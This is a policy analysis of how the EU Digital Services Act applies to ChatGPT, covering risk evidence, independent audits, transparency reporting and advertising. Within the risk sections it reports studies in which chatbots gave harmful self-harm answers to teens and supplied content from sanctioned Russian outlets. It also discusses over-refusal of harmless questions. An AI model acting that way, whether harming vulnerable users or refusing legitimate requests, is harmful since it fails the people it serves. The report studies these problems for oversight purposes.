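Evidence about minors is weaker still. For its report *Fake Friend* (2025), the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate repeatedly sent OpenAI's model 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and judged 53% of the 1,200 answers harmful. The group used the developer interface for this count, so the figure does not measure what teenagers see in the app. The test also predates GPT-5. In the month the report was published, the parents of a 16-year-old in California who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. A single case can show how severe a harm might be, but not how common it is.

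OpenAI announced new protections a week after the lawsuit. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that it wanted to launch as many as possible by the end of the year. There are two main ones:

- **Parental controls**, which OpenAI launched in September 2025, let a parent link their account to a teenager's. The parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off features such as memory, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress.
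- **Age prediction** estimates from a person's behaviour whether they are under 18 and then applies stricter rules. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) described it as a way to identify children automatically.

OpenAI offered the parental controls to all users, including those in the EU. It began launching age prediction more widely in January 2026 but said the EU would follow some weeks later because of regional requirements. That announcement does not show whether the system now works in all 27 EU countries or how accurate it is in languages other than English. OpenAI will have to answer both questions in its first risk assessment if it wants to rely on age prediction as a measure under Article 35.

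Parental controls help only families that set them up. The teenager has to agree to link accounts, and can avoid the controls by opening a second account or using ChatGPT without logging in. The children at greatest risk may be those whose parents are least involved. Age prediction covers more people, but it mistakes some minors for adults and some adults for minors.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of a million users are minors, and that the system recognises 90% of them but also mistakes 5% of adults for minors. It would correctly restrict 45,000 minors, miss 5,000 and wrongly restrict 47,500 adults. More than half of the restricted users would be adults. They could prove their age with a selfie or an identity document, but this would give OpenAI more of their personal data, and privacy is also a fundamental right.

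OpenAI has little direct guidance on where to strike this balance. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors interpret Article 28, which binds only platforms. They are still a useful model because they accept age estimation for moderate risks and recommend stricter verification for the most serious ones, such as pornography.

### Illegal content

The most specific evidence on illegal content concerns Russian state media. The EU banned the broadcasting of RT and Sputnik in March 2022 and has added other outlets since. In June and August 2026, the campaign group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) asked six chatbots for news from these outlets. The Insider reported that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok produced full summaries with links and verbatim excerpts. Gemini and France's Vibe complied only after repeated requests. Only Meta AI refused, which shows that refusal is technically possible.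 Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that some chatbots provided the content even after opening pages that stated the outlets were under sanctions.

RSF's researchers asked for the banned material by name, but an earlier study, *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), used questions that did not. Researchers from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek 15 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages, which gave 300 answers. Overall, 18% of the answers cited sources linked to the Russian state, with 11% doing so for neutral questions and 24% for questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. ChatGPT cited the most such sources, and nearly three times as many for the loaded questions as for the neutral ones.

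Each chatbot gave only 75 answers, so the comparison between them is rough, and Maristany de las Casas did not state which version of ChatGPT the researchers used. The study nevertheless found that, in three languages, ChatGPT cited an RT article that an obscure Azerbaijani website had republished, and placed it among verified sources. A simple block on web addresses would miss this, so OpenAI would have to recognise the text itself.

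ChatGPT does not necessarily present these outlets' claims as true. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test in which NPR and the rating company NewsGuard asked six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on foreign propaganda, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claim. A chatbot can point out a falsehood in the question, whereas a traditional search engine mostly looks for pages that match the question. ChatGPT may therefore be better than older search engines at resisting propaganda and still be poor at keeping out banned sources.

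It is also unclear whether a chatbot breaks the ban by summarising an RT article. The sanctions forbid companies to broadcast the outlets' content or help others do so, and the EU wrote them with television, websites and apps in mind. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked the Commission to clarify how they apply to chatbots. RSF has called for an investigation of OpenAI under the DSA. OpenAI told RSF that it took the findings seriously and would "look more closely" at them.

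In July 2026, OpenAI responded more defensively to another study. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports OpenAI's objection that the researchers had tested a retired model available only to developers. The objection is reasonable, but OpenAI is best placed to address it by running the same questions on its current product and publishing the results.

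Most of the evidence on other illegal content consists of counts. OpenAI sent about 75,000 reports of suspected child sexual abuse material to the US clearing house in the first half of 2025, compared with fewer than 1,000 a year earlier. The rise could reflect more abuse, more users, new ways to upload images or better detection. The company scans uploads, trains its models to refuse illegal requests and closes accounts. None of the studies above tests how often the models fail to refuse such requests in Europe.

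They also leave out shopping. The first yearly report on systemic risks under the DSA lists dangerous and counterfeit goods among the main risks, according to a summary by the Polish regulator UKE, *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks*. ChatGPT increasingly recommends products, so it could send buyers to such goods.

### Visits to publishers

Publishers' complaint about Google's AI summaries could equally apply to ChatGPT. If its answers reduce visits to news sites, fewer newsrooms may be able to afford to report the news. This risk comes from web search, so it falls within even the narrowest reading of the designation.

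Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026). This figure is self-reported and may count someone who clicks once a month the same as someone who clicks every day. It does not show what share of answers leads to a visit, which is what publishers need to know.

Better measurements exist for Google. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to a results page with an AI summary, and in 15% of visits to one without. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of cases. The summaries may not have caused the whole difference, because people may get them mainly for simple questions that need no further reading. The EBU cites the *Financial Times*, which reported a fall of 25–30%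 in readers arriving from search engines, but that figure also mostly reflects Google.

ChatGPT's own effect is harder to isolate. Some of its users would otherwise have searched on Google and opened an article. Others would not have looked for the news at all, so any click from them is a gain for the publisher. Only a comparison with what people would have done without ChatGPT could separate the two groups. OpenAI could provide some of the data by publishing, for each country, how often ChatGPT shows links to news sites and how often people open them.

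OpenAI points to its links and to its licensing agreements with publishers. Websites can also block its search crawler, but then they may disappear from the answers. The agreements bring money to the publishers that have them, mostly large ones. If ChatGPT also cited those partners more often, a measure meant to help the press could narrow the choice of sources. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Information Map* (2026) records which sources ten AI systems, including ChatGPT, display when people in Hungary ask about news and politics. OpenAI could repeat the exercise across the EU to check whether ChatGPT cites its partners more often than other outlets.

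### Whether these duties suppress lawful speech

Critics argue that Article 35 pushes companies to restrict legal speech. In their view, categories such as "civic discourse" are vague, and a company faces large fines for doing too little but is unlikely to be fined for doing too much, so its safest course is to remove or refuse anything controversial. The US House Judiciary Committee made this case in a July 2025 staff report, which called the DSA a threat of foreign censorship. According to the committee, a training exercise at a Commission workshop treated the sentence "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech.

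Defenders of the law reply that Articles 34 and 35 themselves protect fundamental rights, as *Reasonable, proportionate and effective* (2025) notes, and that these include free expression. That paper is by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. Recital 86 says companies should avoid unnecessarily restricting the use of their service, and it singles out freedom of expression. On this reading, a chatbot that refused to discuss immigration before an election would create a systemic risk.

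The reply is legally sound, but it depends on someone noticing the restriction. When a social network deletes a post, the author usually finds out and can complain. ChatGPT's users have no such right under the DSA unless part of ChatGPT is a platform, and they often cannot tell when an answer omits a party or an argument, because the text looks complete. In the Hungarian test, ChatGPT left Tisza out of most answers, and nobody suggests that a regulator had requested this.

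The danger to free expression also differs between measures. Linking to the electoral authority, labelling a source as state-controlled or admitting doubt gives the user more information, whereas a refusal withholds it. Blocking sanctioned outlets could stop a journalist from looking up RT's claims to rebut them. OpenAI could reasonably try the measures that add information first, and refuse only where the content is illegal or the possible harm is severe.

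OpenAI would also have to measure how often ChatGPT answers dangerous questions without enough care and how often it refuses harmless ones. It could match each set of dangerous questions with a set of harmless ones that ChatGPT should answer fully, and report the results together. With medicines, for example, the first set could ask whether to stop a blood thinner without seeing a doctor, and the second could ask how blood thinners work. If a new filter improved ChatGPT's results on the first set but made it refuse the second, the Commission would have evidence that the filter was disproportionate.

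## How the independent audits work

Article 37 of the DSA requires OpenAI to pay for an independent audit of ChatGPT at least once a year. The auditor checks whether OpenAI has met its legal duties, including the duty to find and reduce risks. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules for audits. In the first two rounds of audits, most companies received a negative overall opinion, usually over procedures such as handling complaints and rarely over how well they had dealt with risks.

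### Who may audit OpenAI

OpenAI chooses its own auditor, but it must first check that the candidate meets the conditions in Article 37. The auditor must be independent of OpenAI and free of conflicts of interest. In particular, it must not:

- have sold OpenAI other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, or sell it any in the 12 months after;
- have audited OpenAI under the DSA for more than ten years in a row;
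- accept a fee that depends on the result.

The ban on other services rules out a firm that has recently helped OpenAI prepare for the DSA, for example by drafting its risk assessment or testing its filters. It does not rule out the firm that audits OpenAI's accounts.

An auditor also needs expertise in risk management and in the technology. Few firms know both auditing and language models well, so the audit regulation lets several organisations pool their expertise and share the work, as long as each is independent.

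### What the auditor checks and what it can see

The audit covers every duty in Chapter III of the DSA that applies to OpenAI, from the contact points in Article 11 to the public reports in Article 42. It also covers any commitments OpenAI makes under the DSA's codes of conduct and crisis protocols. The AI Act's code of practice is not one of these codes.

OpenAI and its auditor must list all the audited duties in their contract, and the auditor must attach the contract to its report. The list should show, for example, whether OpenAI treats its public catalogue of custom GPTs as a platform. But the list may reflect only OpenAI's view. In the audit report Microsoft (2024) published for Bing, the accounting firm Deloitte left Microsoft to determine which duties applied.

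Before the audit starts, OpenAI must describe its internal controls, the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and the relevant algorithms. The auditor can then request any data it needs, including personal data, and must have access to OpenAI's staff, premises and test systems. OpenAI must also help the auditor get information from contractors, which could include the outside search providers that ChatGPT uses. An auditor can therefore study real conversations and internal test results, which were not available for the public studies of ChatGPT.

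### How the auditor reaches an opinion

For each duty, the European Commission's rules require the auditor to:

1. estimate the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion, given the nature of the service, the quality of the company's controls and the chance of missing an error;
2. set criteria for compliance and a "materiality threshold", which is how large an error must be to affect the conclusion;
3. test the company's internal controls;
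4. analyse other evidence of compliance, such as records and system logs;
5. test the system itself if it has reasonable doubts or considers a test necessary.

The evidence must give the auditor "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence. The auditor can test algorithms, for example, by running experiments in a simulated environment, trying to make the live product fail, or trying to reproduce the company's accuracy figures.

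The audit regulation specifically mentions chat functions based on large language models. An auditor should first examine the company's controls over these functions, then choose tests based on how robust those controls are. If OpenAI's controls look strong, an auditor might do little direct testing of ChatGPT. That would be hard to justify for election questions, because the Commission's election guidelines warn of errors in AI answers, and Commission guidance can itself give an auditor reasonable doubts.

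The auditor gives one of three conclusions on each duty:

- **Positive** means that the company complied.
- **Positive with comments** means that it complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks on the company's benchmarks.
- **Negative** means that it did not comply.

A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If the auditor cannot reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance, it must explain why in what auditors call a disclaimer.

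### What happens after a negative finding

The auditor recommends measures and a timetable for fixing the problem. OpenAI then has one month to adopt an audit implementation report setting out how it will respond. It may reject a recommendation, but it must give its reasons and describe any alternative measures.

Google's second implementation report shows how much freedom this leaves. Google's auditor, EY, passed YouTube with comments on its duty to let people report illegal content, and recommended that all desktop users be able to do so from the page they were viewing. Google said only that it would consider how far a change was necessary, because people could already use a web form. Where EY found failures that still needed work, it usually gave Google six months to correct them.

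A negative opinion carries no penalty in itself, but the Commission can use the findings in its supervision. The next audit shows whether the company has solved the problem. In Google's second audit, nine of the 21 negative findings concerned first-year problems that Google had corrected during the second year.

### Results of the first two rounds

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the second-round results of 23 services, including Google Search and Bing. KPMG sells these audits, but its figures come from published reports. Nineteen of the services received a negative overall opinion. Only the adult site Stripchat received a fully positive one, while Snapchat's was positive with comments. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion because the Commission was investigating them.

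The results for individual duties are more informative, since one failure is enough to make the overall opinion negative. The share of negative conclusions fell from 11% in the first round to 6% in the second. These duties had the highest failure rates in the second round:

| Duty | Negative in first round | Negative in second round | Does it apply to ChatGPT? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people the outcome of their notices about illegal content and how to contest it (Article 16(5)) | 15% | 43% | Only for material it stores |
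| Suspend people who often send unfounded notices (Article 23(2)) | 15% | 25% | Only if part of it is a platform |
| Tell users the outcome of their complaints (Article 20(5)) | 15% | 24% | Only if part of it is a platform |
| Publish extra figures on disputes and suspensions (Article 24(1)) | 36% | 24% | Only if part of it is a platform |
| Give priority to notices from trusted flaggers (Article 22(1)) | 0% | 23% | Only if part of it is a platform |
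| Publish complete content moderation reports (Article 15(1)) | 31% | 22% | Yes |

Most of these duties do not apply to search engines, so OpenAI's audit could contain fewer failures than a social network's even if ChatGPT were no safer. On risk mitigation under Article 35, which does apply to OpenAI, 30% of services passed without comment, 43% passed with comments, and 9% failed. Auditors reached no conclusion on 17%.

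EY audited all five of Google's designated services in both rounds. In the second round it examined 352 duties, 41 of them for Google Search. All five services received a negative overall opinion, so Google Search must have failed at least one duty. It is not among the services with failures outstanding at the end of the audit period, so Google had corrected any failures by then. EY passed Google Search on risk assessment and mitigation, with comments mostly about documentation. It also wanted Google to track more closely the planned and actual dates for introducing each safety measure.

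Google complained, with some justification, that the "binary standard" for the overall opinion gives a misleading picture. Three of its other services failed a duty because two of the 30 decisions EY sampled did not tell people how to contest them. The error rate was 6.7%, above EY's threshold of 5%, but with such a small sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 22%. One error would have been below the threshold, and the difference between one error and two could easily be chance.

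In the first round, Deloitte examined 35 duties for Bing. It found that Bing had complied with 27 and failed three, and reached no conclusion on the other five. Microsoft attributed the failures to processes that were still immature in the first year. KPMG's figures show, by elimination, that the overall audit opinion on Bing was negative in the second round, as in the first.

In one of its five disclaimers, Deloitte said it could not verify Bing's user numbers, partly because Microsoft had not kept complete records of errors in the systems that calculated them. OpenAI will also have to show its auditor how it produces the user count that led to ChatGPT's designation.

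### What auditors have left out

The first audits relied heavily on paperwork when covering systemic risks. Auditors checked whether companies had a documented process and had linked each risk to a measure to address it, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). Deloitte, for example, recalculated Microsoft's risk scores to check them against the company's own ranking. This can reveal arithmetic errors but not risks that Microsoft failed to consider. Only X received a negative conclusion under Articles 34 or 35.

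In May 2024, the Commission demanded documents on Bing's AI features because it suspected a breach, EUbusiness reported. Three months later, Deloitte did not fail Bing on its risk duties. The Commission had not established a breach, so Deloitte was not necessarily wrong. But a company can get through an audit while the regulator still has serious doubts about the same subject.

*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) points out that EY, KPMG and Deloitte all declined to express an opinion on the design, operation and monitoring of algorithms, explaining that algorithms may not always work as intended. Holznagel argues that this is a reason to test them. If an audit of ChatGPT included the same disclaimer, it would leave out almost everything that determines what users read.

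Some auditors also skipped duties that the Commission was investigating. EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, including those on risk assessment and mitigation, because the investigations might produce contrary evidence. Holznagel finds no basis for this in Article 37. The audit regulation does let auditors withhold a conclusion if they lack evidence, but EY wrote that Facebook's owner, Meta, had cooperated fully. By contrast, the consulting firm FTI audited X's risk duties despite an open investigation and reported that it had seen no evidence of "robust and effective" assessments. If the Commission opens a case against OpenAI in 2027, whether the audit covers the most disputed duties will depend on which approach the auditor takes.

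### Why a chatbot is harder to audit

ChatGPT's answers vary from day to day and from user to user, so an auditor has to estimate an error rate from many answers. A company's terms and conditions are the same for every user, so the auditor can inspect them once.

ChatGPT will also change during the first audit period, which starts when the duties take effect and must end early enough for the auditor to finish its report within a year. The European Commission's rules require samples to represent the whole period and take account of relevant changes to the service. The auditor must also compare how the company dealt with each risk before and after introducing a safety measure. OpenAI would help its auditor by keeping old model versions available for testing, because records of old answers cannot show how a retired model would have handled a new question.

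The hardest problem is deciding when OpenAI has reduced a risk enough. No law or agreed standard sets an acceptable rate of wrong medical or electoral answers. Under the audit regulation, auditors base their criteria on the company's own benchmarks, which may be too vague to help. Microsoft, for instance, defined a "critical impact" as one "of significant or particularly great impact or effect", which only restates the legal term. If OpenAI set itself a lenient benchmark and met it, the auditor could pass the company and add a comment that the benchmark was too low.

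Holznagel argues that auditors must interpret the law themselves, because otherwise they only check whether a company follows its own reading of it. This is the better view, since Article 37 requires auditors to assess whether the company complies with the DSA. Results would be less uniform, because two auditors could reasonably choose different limits for the same risk. But auditors would have to explain their choices, and the Commission and the courts could then correct them.

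### A test with election questions

An auditor could measure ChatGPT's reliability on elections in the following way:

1. Write 100 questions with answers that anyone can check, such as registration deadlines and the names of candidates.
2. Adapt them to five EU countries with different languages, and take the correct answers from each country's electoral authority.
3. Ask the live product each question four times, in new conversations on different days. This gives 400 answers per language and 2,000 in total.
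4. Have native speakers mark the answers without knowing which model version wrote them.
5. Keep the questions secret from OpenAI, and repeat the test after each major model change.

Suppose 40 of the 400 French answers are wrong, an error rate of 10%. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the error rate and n is the number of independent answers. If all 400 answers are independent, the margin is about 3 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 7% and 13%.

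However, four answers to the same question are not fully independent. If ChatGPT always answered a given question the same way, repeating it would add nothing, and the French sample would be equivalent to only 100 answers, with a margin of about 6 points. The real margin would be between 3 and 6 points. An auditor with a limited budget would therefore usually get a more precise error rate by adding questions than by repeating them. Some repetition is still useful because it shows which questions ChatGPT answers inconsistently.

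Auditors need larger samples to detect rare but serious errors. If none of the 400 French answers gave a wrong polling date, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.75%, or 7,500 wrong dates per million answers, even if all the answers were independent.

The auditor would also have to decide in advance what counts as a failure. Applying EY's 5% threshold to every kind of mistake would be a poor choice, because a wrong polling date, unlike a misspelled candidate's name, can make someone miss the vote. A stricter auditor might allow errors as serious as a wrong polling date in at most 1% of answers. To show with 95% confidence that ChatGPT met that limit, the auditor would need about 300 independent answers with no such errors.

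The auditor could draw some of the 100 questions from real conversations, after removing personal details. Otherwise, OpenAI could object that invented questions do not represent what Europeans ask ChatGPT.

### Whether auditors who depend on their clients can be strict

Companies choose their own auditors, as *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) notes. Companies also pay the auditors, so an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason not to be too demanding. The ban on result-based fees does not remove this incentive, because the company can hire another firm the next year. The ten-year limit still allows a long and profitable relationship.

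The results so far partly answer this criticism. Auditors gave most of their paying clients a negative overall opinion, and FTI severely criticised X's risk assessments. The public can also read the reports and the attached contracts, except for confidential parts. Under the audit regulation, audits are only one of several sources of information for regulators, and Zornetta (2026) also examines them as part of a wider system of transparency rules.

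Most of the failures that auditors reported were easy to count, such as late replies and missing translations. They show that auditors will report a clear breach, but not that they will challenge a client's judgement about a serious risk. The client's influence over the audit criteria may matter more than who pays the auditor. EY's contract with Meta stated that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation, and Microsoft wrote the criteria for Bing's audit. An auditor appointed by a regulator might well reach the same conclusions if it used the same criteria. The Commission could reduce the problem by publishing minimum tests for chatbots, which would also make it easier to compare OpenAI's results with those of Google and Microsoft.

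### OpenAI's auditor

OpenAI is not known to have named an auditor. Neither Olaizola Rosenblat nor Pinsent Masons mentioned one when they described the audit duty in September 2026. OpenAI does not have to announce its choice in advance, and it may not have made one yet. Deloitte signed its contract for Bing's first audit more than five months after the audited period began. Article 37 requires the audit report to name the auditor, so the public will learn the name by the time OpenAI publishes the report.

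## What OpenAI must report to the public

Under the DSA, OpenAI must publish the audit report and the results of its risk assessment, report on content moderation every six months, and provide its terms of use in every official EU language. Its yearly moderation reports for 2024 and 2025 give an early idea of what the public will learn.

### The six-monthly moderation reports

Under Article 15, a company must report the orders it received from national authorities, the notices of illegal content that people sent it, the restrictions it imposed on its own initiative and the complaints it received. It must also describe its automated tools, including their accuracy and possible error rate. Article 42 also requires very large services to report their user numbers for each EU country.

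Since July 2025, companies have had to report using the standard templates in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), one for numbers and one for explanations. They must keep each report online for at least five years. Each row of the templates names the providers that must fill it in.

| Information | Providers named in the template | Does it apply to ChatGPT? |
|---|---|---|
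| Orders from national authorities | All | Yes |
| Notices of illegal content | Hosts | Only for material it stores |
| Restrictions on the company's own initiative, by reason and type | All | Yes |
| Number of complaints | All | Yes |
| Outcomes of complaints and disputes | Platforms | Only if part of it is a platform |
| Use and accuracy of automated moderation | All | Yes |
| The same, for each language | Very large platforms | No |
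| Number, languages and training of moderators | Very large platforms | No |
| Users in each EU country | Very large platforms and search engines | Yes |

A company leaves a row blank if the row does not apply to its service, and enters zero if the row applies but there was nothing to count. If OpenAI leaves the platform rows blank for ChatGPT, readers will know that it does not regard ChatGPT as a platform.

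Article 42(2) requires very large online platforms, but not very large search engines, to report on their moderation teams. It names only "providers of very large online platforms", whereas the article's other four paragraphs also name search engines, as the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 42 DSA* shows. The European Commission states in its online overview that search engines must report on their moderation teams too, but its templates follow the article.

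OpenAI therefore does not have to publish how many of its moderators understand Hungarian, or how often its filters make mistakes in Estonian. It must still consider differences between languages in its risk assessment, so some of this information could appear there.

The national user numbers will be new, because OpenAI's regular user updates give only an EU total. Comparing them with each country's population is a quick way to spot double counting. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) did this for eight social networks in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. YouTube had reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents, even though the figure covered only signed-in users.

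The Commission requires a separate report for each service, so OpenAI will have to decide which service the designation covers. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT and ChatGPT Search as two services, alongside its catalogue of custom GPTs, its developer forum and the video generator Sora. If OpenAI files six-monthly reports only for ChatGPT Search, it will have adopted the narrow reading of the designation.

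### Orders from authorities

OpenAI reported no orders from EU authorities for 2024 or 2025. But it defines orders as those issued under Articles 9 and 10 of the DSA, which cover orders to act against illegal content or provide information about users. In its templates, the European Commission asks for all orders from national authorities, "including but not limited to" those under the two articles. OpenAI's count could therefore leave out a police demand for a suspect's chat history under national criminal law.

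OpenAI reports the number of government requests for user data separately from its DSA reports. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 requests for content, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests. These totals do not separate EU governments from others, so they cannot show how many orders are missing from the DSA reports.

The reports for the two older search engines have similar limits. Microsoft (2025) reported zero orders to act against illegal content on Bing in the second half of 2024, but it counted only content "provided by recipients of the service". On a strict reading, that excludes web pages that Bing only indexes. Google's *EU DSA Report* for the first half of 2025 counts only orders that meet the requirements of Articles 9 and 10. Google covers other government requests in its voluntary reports. A low count is therefore weak evidence that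 governments rarely intervene in search results.

### Notices, restrictions and appeals

OpenAI publishes its counts of notices and restrictions in spreadsheets. Its cover letter for 2025 explains how the company compiled them, and some of its choices could mislead readers.

The clearest example is the number of suspensions, in which OpenAI includes warnings, although someone who has only received a warning can still use ChatGPT. Under the Commission's instructions, a measure counts as a suspension only if it resulted in one. The template has no column for warnings, but OpenAI could report them separately, since the Commission encourages companies to provide more detail.

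The response times reported for broad categories, such as the protection of minors, can also be misleading. OpenAI calculates the median time for each sub-category and then takes the median of those medians, however many reports each sub-category contains. If it handled 1,000 reports in one sub-category in about an hour each, two in a second in 50 hours each, and two in a third in 100 hours each, it would report 50 hours for the whole category, although it handled nearly all the reports in about an hour.

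OpenAI lists each notice under the category chosen by the person who reported the content, even if OpenAI found a different problem or none. If one piece of content leads to several restrictions, such as removing it and closing the account, OpenAI counts each one.

The reports also reveal little about how much illegal content OpenAI finds. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 17 February to 31 December 2024 attributes every restriction the company imposed on its own initiative to its terms of use and none to the law, because OpenAI checks content against its own rules first. The report also lists uploading child sexual abuse material as a reason for closing an account, so a zero under "illegal content" does not mean that OpenAI found none.

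People whose accounts OpenAI has closed can generally appeal, and a human reviews the appeal. However, OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says only that the company "may" tell people why it has restricted their content or account. Article 17 usually requires OpenAI to tell them when it acts as a host and knows how to contact the user.

### Automated moderation and its error rate

OpenAI uses automated tools to scan uploaded images and videos for child sexual abuse material, and to check shared conversations and custom GPTs for other violations. One system tracks each account's violations and sends warnings. After repeated misuse, OpenAI may block access to a service or close the account. It can also remove a custom GPT from its public catalogue automatically. In its 2024 report, OpenAI said that human reviewers typically identified the individual violations that could lead to closing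 an account.

The narrative part of that report discusses accuracy but gives no error rate. It cites a new moderation model's 42% improvement over the previous model on an internal test, which doesn't show how often the new model was wrong. OpenAI also named ten languages in which the new model did better than the old one did in English. Only seven of them are among the EU's 24 official languages.

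The Commission's templates now ask for three measures:

- **Accuracy** is the share of all decisions that were correct.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that really broke the rules.
- **Recall** is the share of rule-breaking items that the system caught.

Accuracy alone can be almost meaningless when violations are rare. If 1,000 of a million shared conversations break the rules, a filter that flags nothing is 99.9% accurate but has a recall of zero. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9% and a recall of 0.15% for user content. For ChatGPT, low precision would mean that the filters often restrict harmless content, and low recall would mean that they miss most violations.

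Outsiders will find it harder to check OpenAI's figures than those of a social network. Platforms must also send a record of each restriction to a public EU database. Trujillo and colleagues compared this database with the platforms' own reports. LinkedIn reported 4 million restrictions that it had imposed on its own initiative for breaches of its terms, but the database contained only about 150,000. Search engines do not have to send such records, so the audit will be the main check on ChatGPT's numbers.

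### What counts as moderation when ChatGPT writes the text

The DSA defines content moderation as action against content "provided by recipients of the service" that is illegal or breaks the service's terms. This usually means content from users. ChatGPT's answers come from OpenAI's own system, so OpenAI's moderation reports could leave out most of what people read on the service.

A suspended account clearly counts if OpenAI suspends it because of what the user typed, uploaded or published. The template has columns for suspending and closing accounts. Disabling a shared conversation or removing a custom GPT counts for the same reason.

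**A filtered source** is less clear, because the content belongs to a website. Recital 77 excludes the owners of indexed websites from a search engine's active users, since they do not actively engage with it. OpenAI could argue that website owners do not provide content to ChatGPT either. But OpenAI already lists blocking a reported search result among its moderation measures, and it should continue to do so. Otherwise, the public would have no record of websites that OpenAI deliberately excluded. A source that ChatGPT simply did not use is different, because OpenAI has not restricted it for breaking a rule.

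**A refusal to answer** is the hardest case. When the model itself declines to write something, this is probably not moderation, because it leaves the user's text in place and restricts only the model's own output. The argument for calling it moderation is that the user provides the prompt, and OpenAI may refuse because the prompt breaks its terms. Article 15 also covers "other related restrictions of the service", which could include a separate filter that blocks a prompt.

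A refusal rate would be more useful than a count of every refusal, which would also be far larger than the report's other figures. If each of ChatGPT search's 185.6 million monthly users in the EU received one refusal a month, a six-monthly report would count about 1.1 billion. In the second half of 2025, TikTok reported about 259 million restrictions that it imposed on its own initiative for breaches of its terms, the most of the eight social networks that Trujillo and colleagues studied.

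The same problem affects complaints about ChatGPT's answers. In September 2025, researchers used the account of a fictional 13-year-old in Ireland to send OpenAI 20 reports about harmful text that ChatGPT had written. They received one reply within two weeks, and it did not identify the report it answered, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. OpenAI could argue that a host's duty to answer notices did not apply, because ChatGPT had written the text and harmful text is not always illegal. It could then also leave such reports out of its count of notices.

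The explanatory template could partly fill this gap because it requires a measure of people's exposure to illegal or prohibited content on the service, such as the share of all views that include it. OpenAI could check a random sample of ChatGPT's answers and publish the percentage that contained such content. OpenAI might object that the template covers only moderation of users' content, but the public would learn more about ChatGPT from this percentage than from the number of closed accounts.

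### Risk and audit reports, and what OpenAI may remove

Article 42(4) requires OpenAI to publish the audit report, the results of its risk assessment and the measures it took. It must also publish its response to the auditor's recommendations and information about any consultations it held on the risks and measures.

The public has no right to the full assessment or the test data behind it. OpenAI may also remove information from the public versions if it thinks publishing it might reveal confidential information about the company or its users, create significant security weaknesses in the service, undermine public security or harm users.

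OpenAI could reasonably remove from its public reports the exact prompts that got around its safeguards, because publishing them would help others do the same. Removing the error rate for medical answers in Polish would be harder to justify, because that figure would not help anyone attack the service. Confidentiality is the ground OpenAI could most easily interpret too broadly, since it might cover contracts with search providers and many internal tests.

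OpenAI makes the initial decision about what to remove from the published reports. It must give regulators the complete reports and its reasons for removing information, but it does not have to publish those reasons. This power applies only to the documents that Article 42(4) covers, so OpenAI cannot use it to withhold figures, such as its number of users in Malta, from the six-monthly moderation reports.

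### Terms of use that people can read

Article 14 requires every intermediary to explain in its terms how it restricts users' content, including its use of algorithms and human review. Very large services must also provide a short, machine-readable summary of the terms, including how people can challenge a decision. They must publish the terms in the official languages of all the EU countries where they offer the service. The moderation and risk reports do not have to appear in all of those languages.

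OpenAI offers ChatGPT across the EU, so Article 14 requires it to publish its terms and conditions in all 24 official EU languages. KPMG lists compliance with Article 14 among the recurring problems in DSA audits of older services.

In late July 2026, the Italian version of OpenAI's page on content moderation, *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*, had an Italian title but English text. This did not breach the language rule, which did not yet apply to ChatGPT. But if OpenAI relies on that page to explain its restrictions under Article 14, it will need to provide the text in Italian for Italian users once the new duties begin.

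## Rules on advertising and on personalised selection of sources

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in Europe on 24 August 2026, a week before the Commission designated the service. From 31 December, Article 39 of the DSA requires the company to keep a public, searchable record of the advertisements. If ChatGPT uses a recommender system to select information for each user, Article 38 requires OpenAI to offer at least one version of that system that does not rely on profiling.

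### How advertising in ChatGPT works

OpenAI first tested advertisements in the United States in February 2026. *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced their launch in 31 European countries, including Norway, where the DSA does not yet apply. Advertisers initially had to buy through OpenAI's sales team or its partners. The Next Web's *ChatGPT Ads hits $1B annualised* reported that OpenAI began letting European businesses buy advertisements themselves on the day of the designation. The repository will therefore have to cover small shops as well as large brands.

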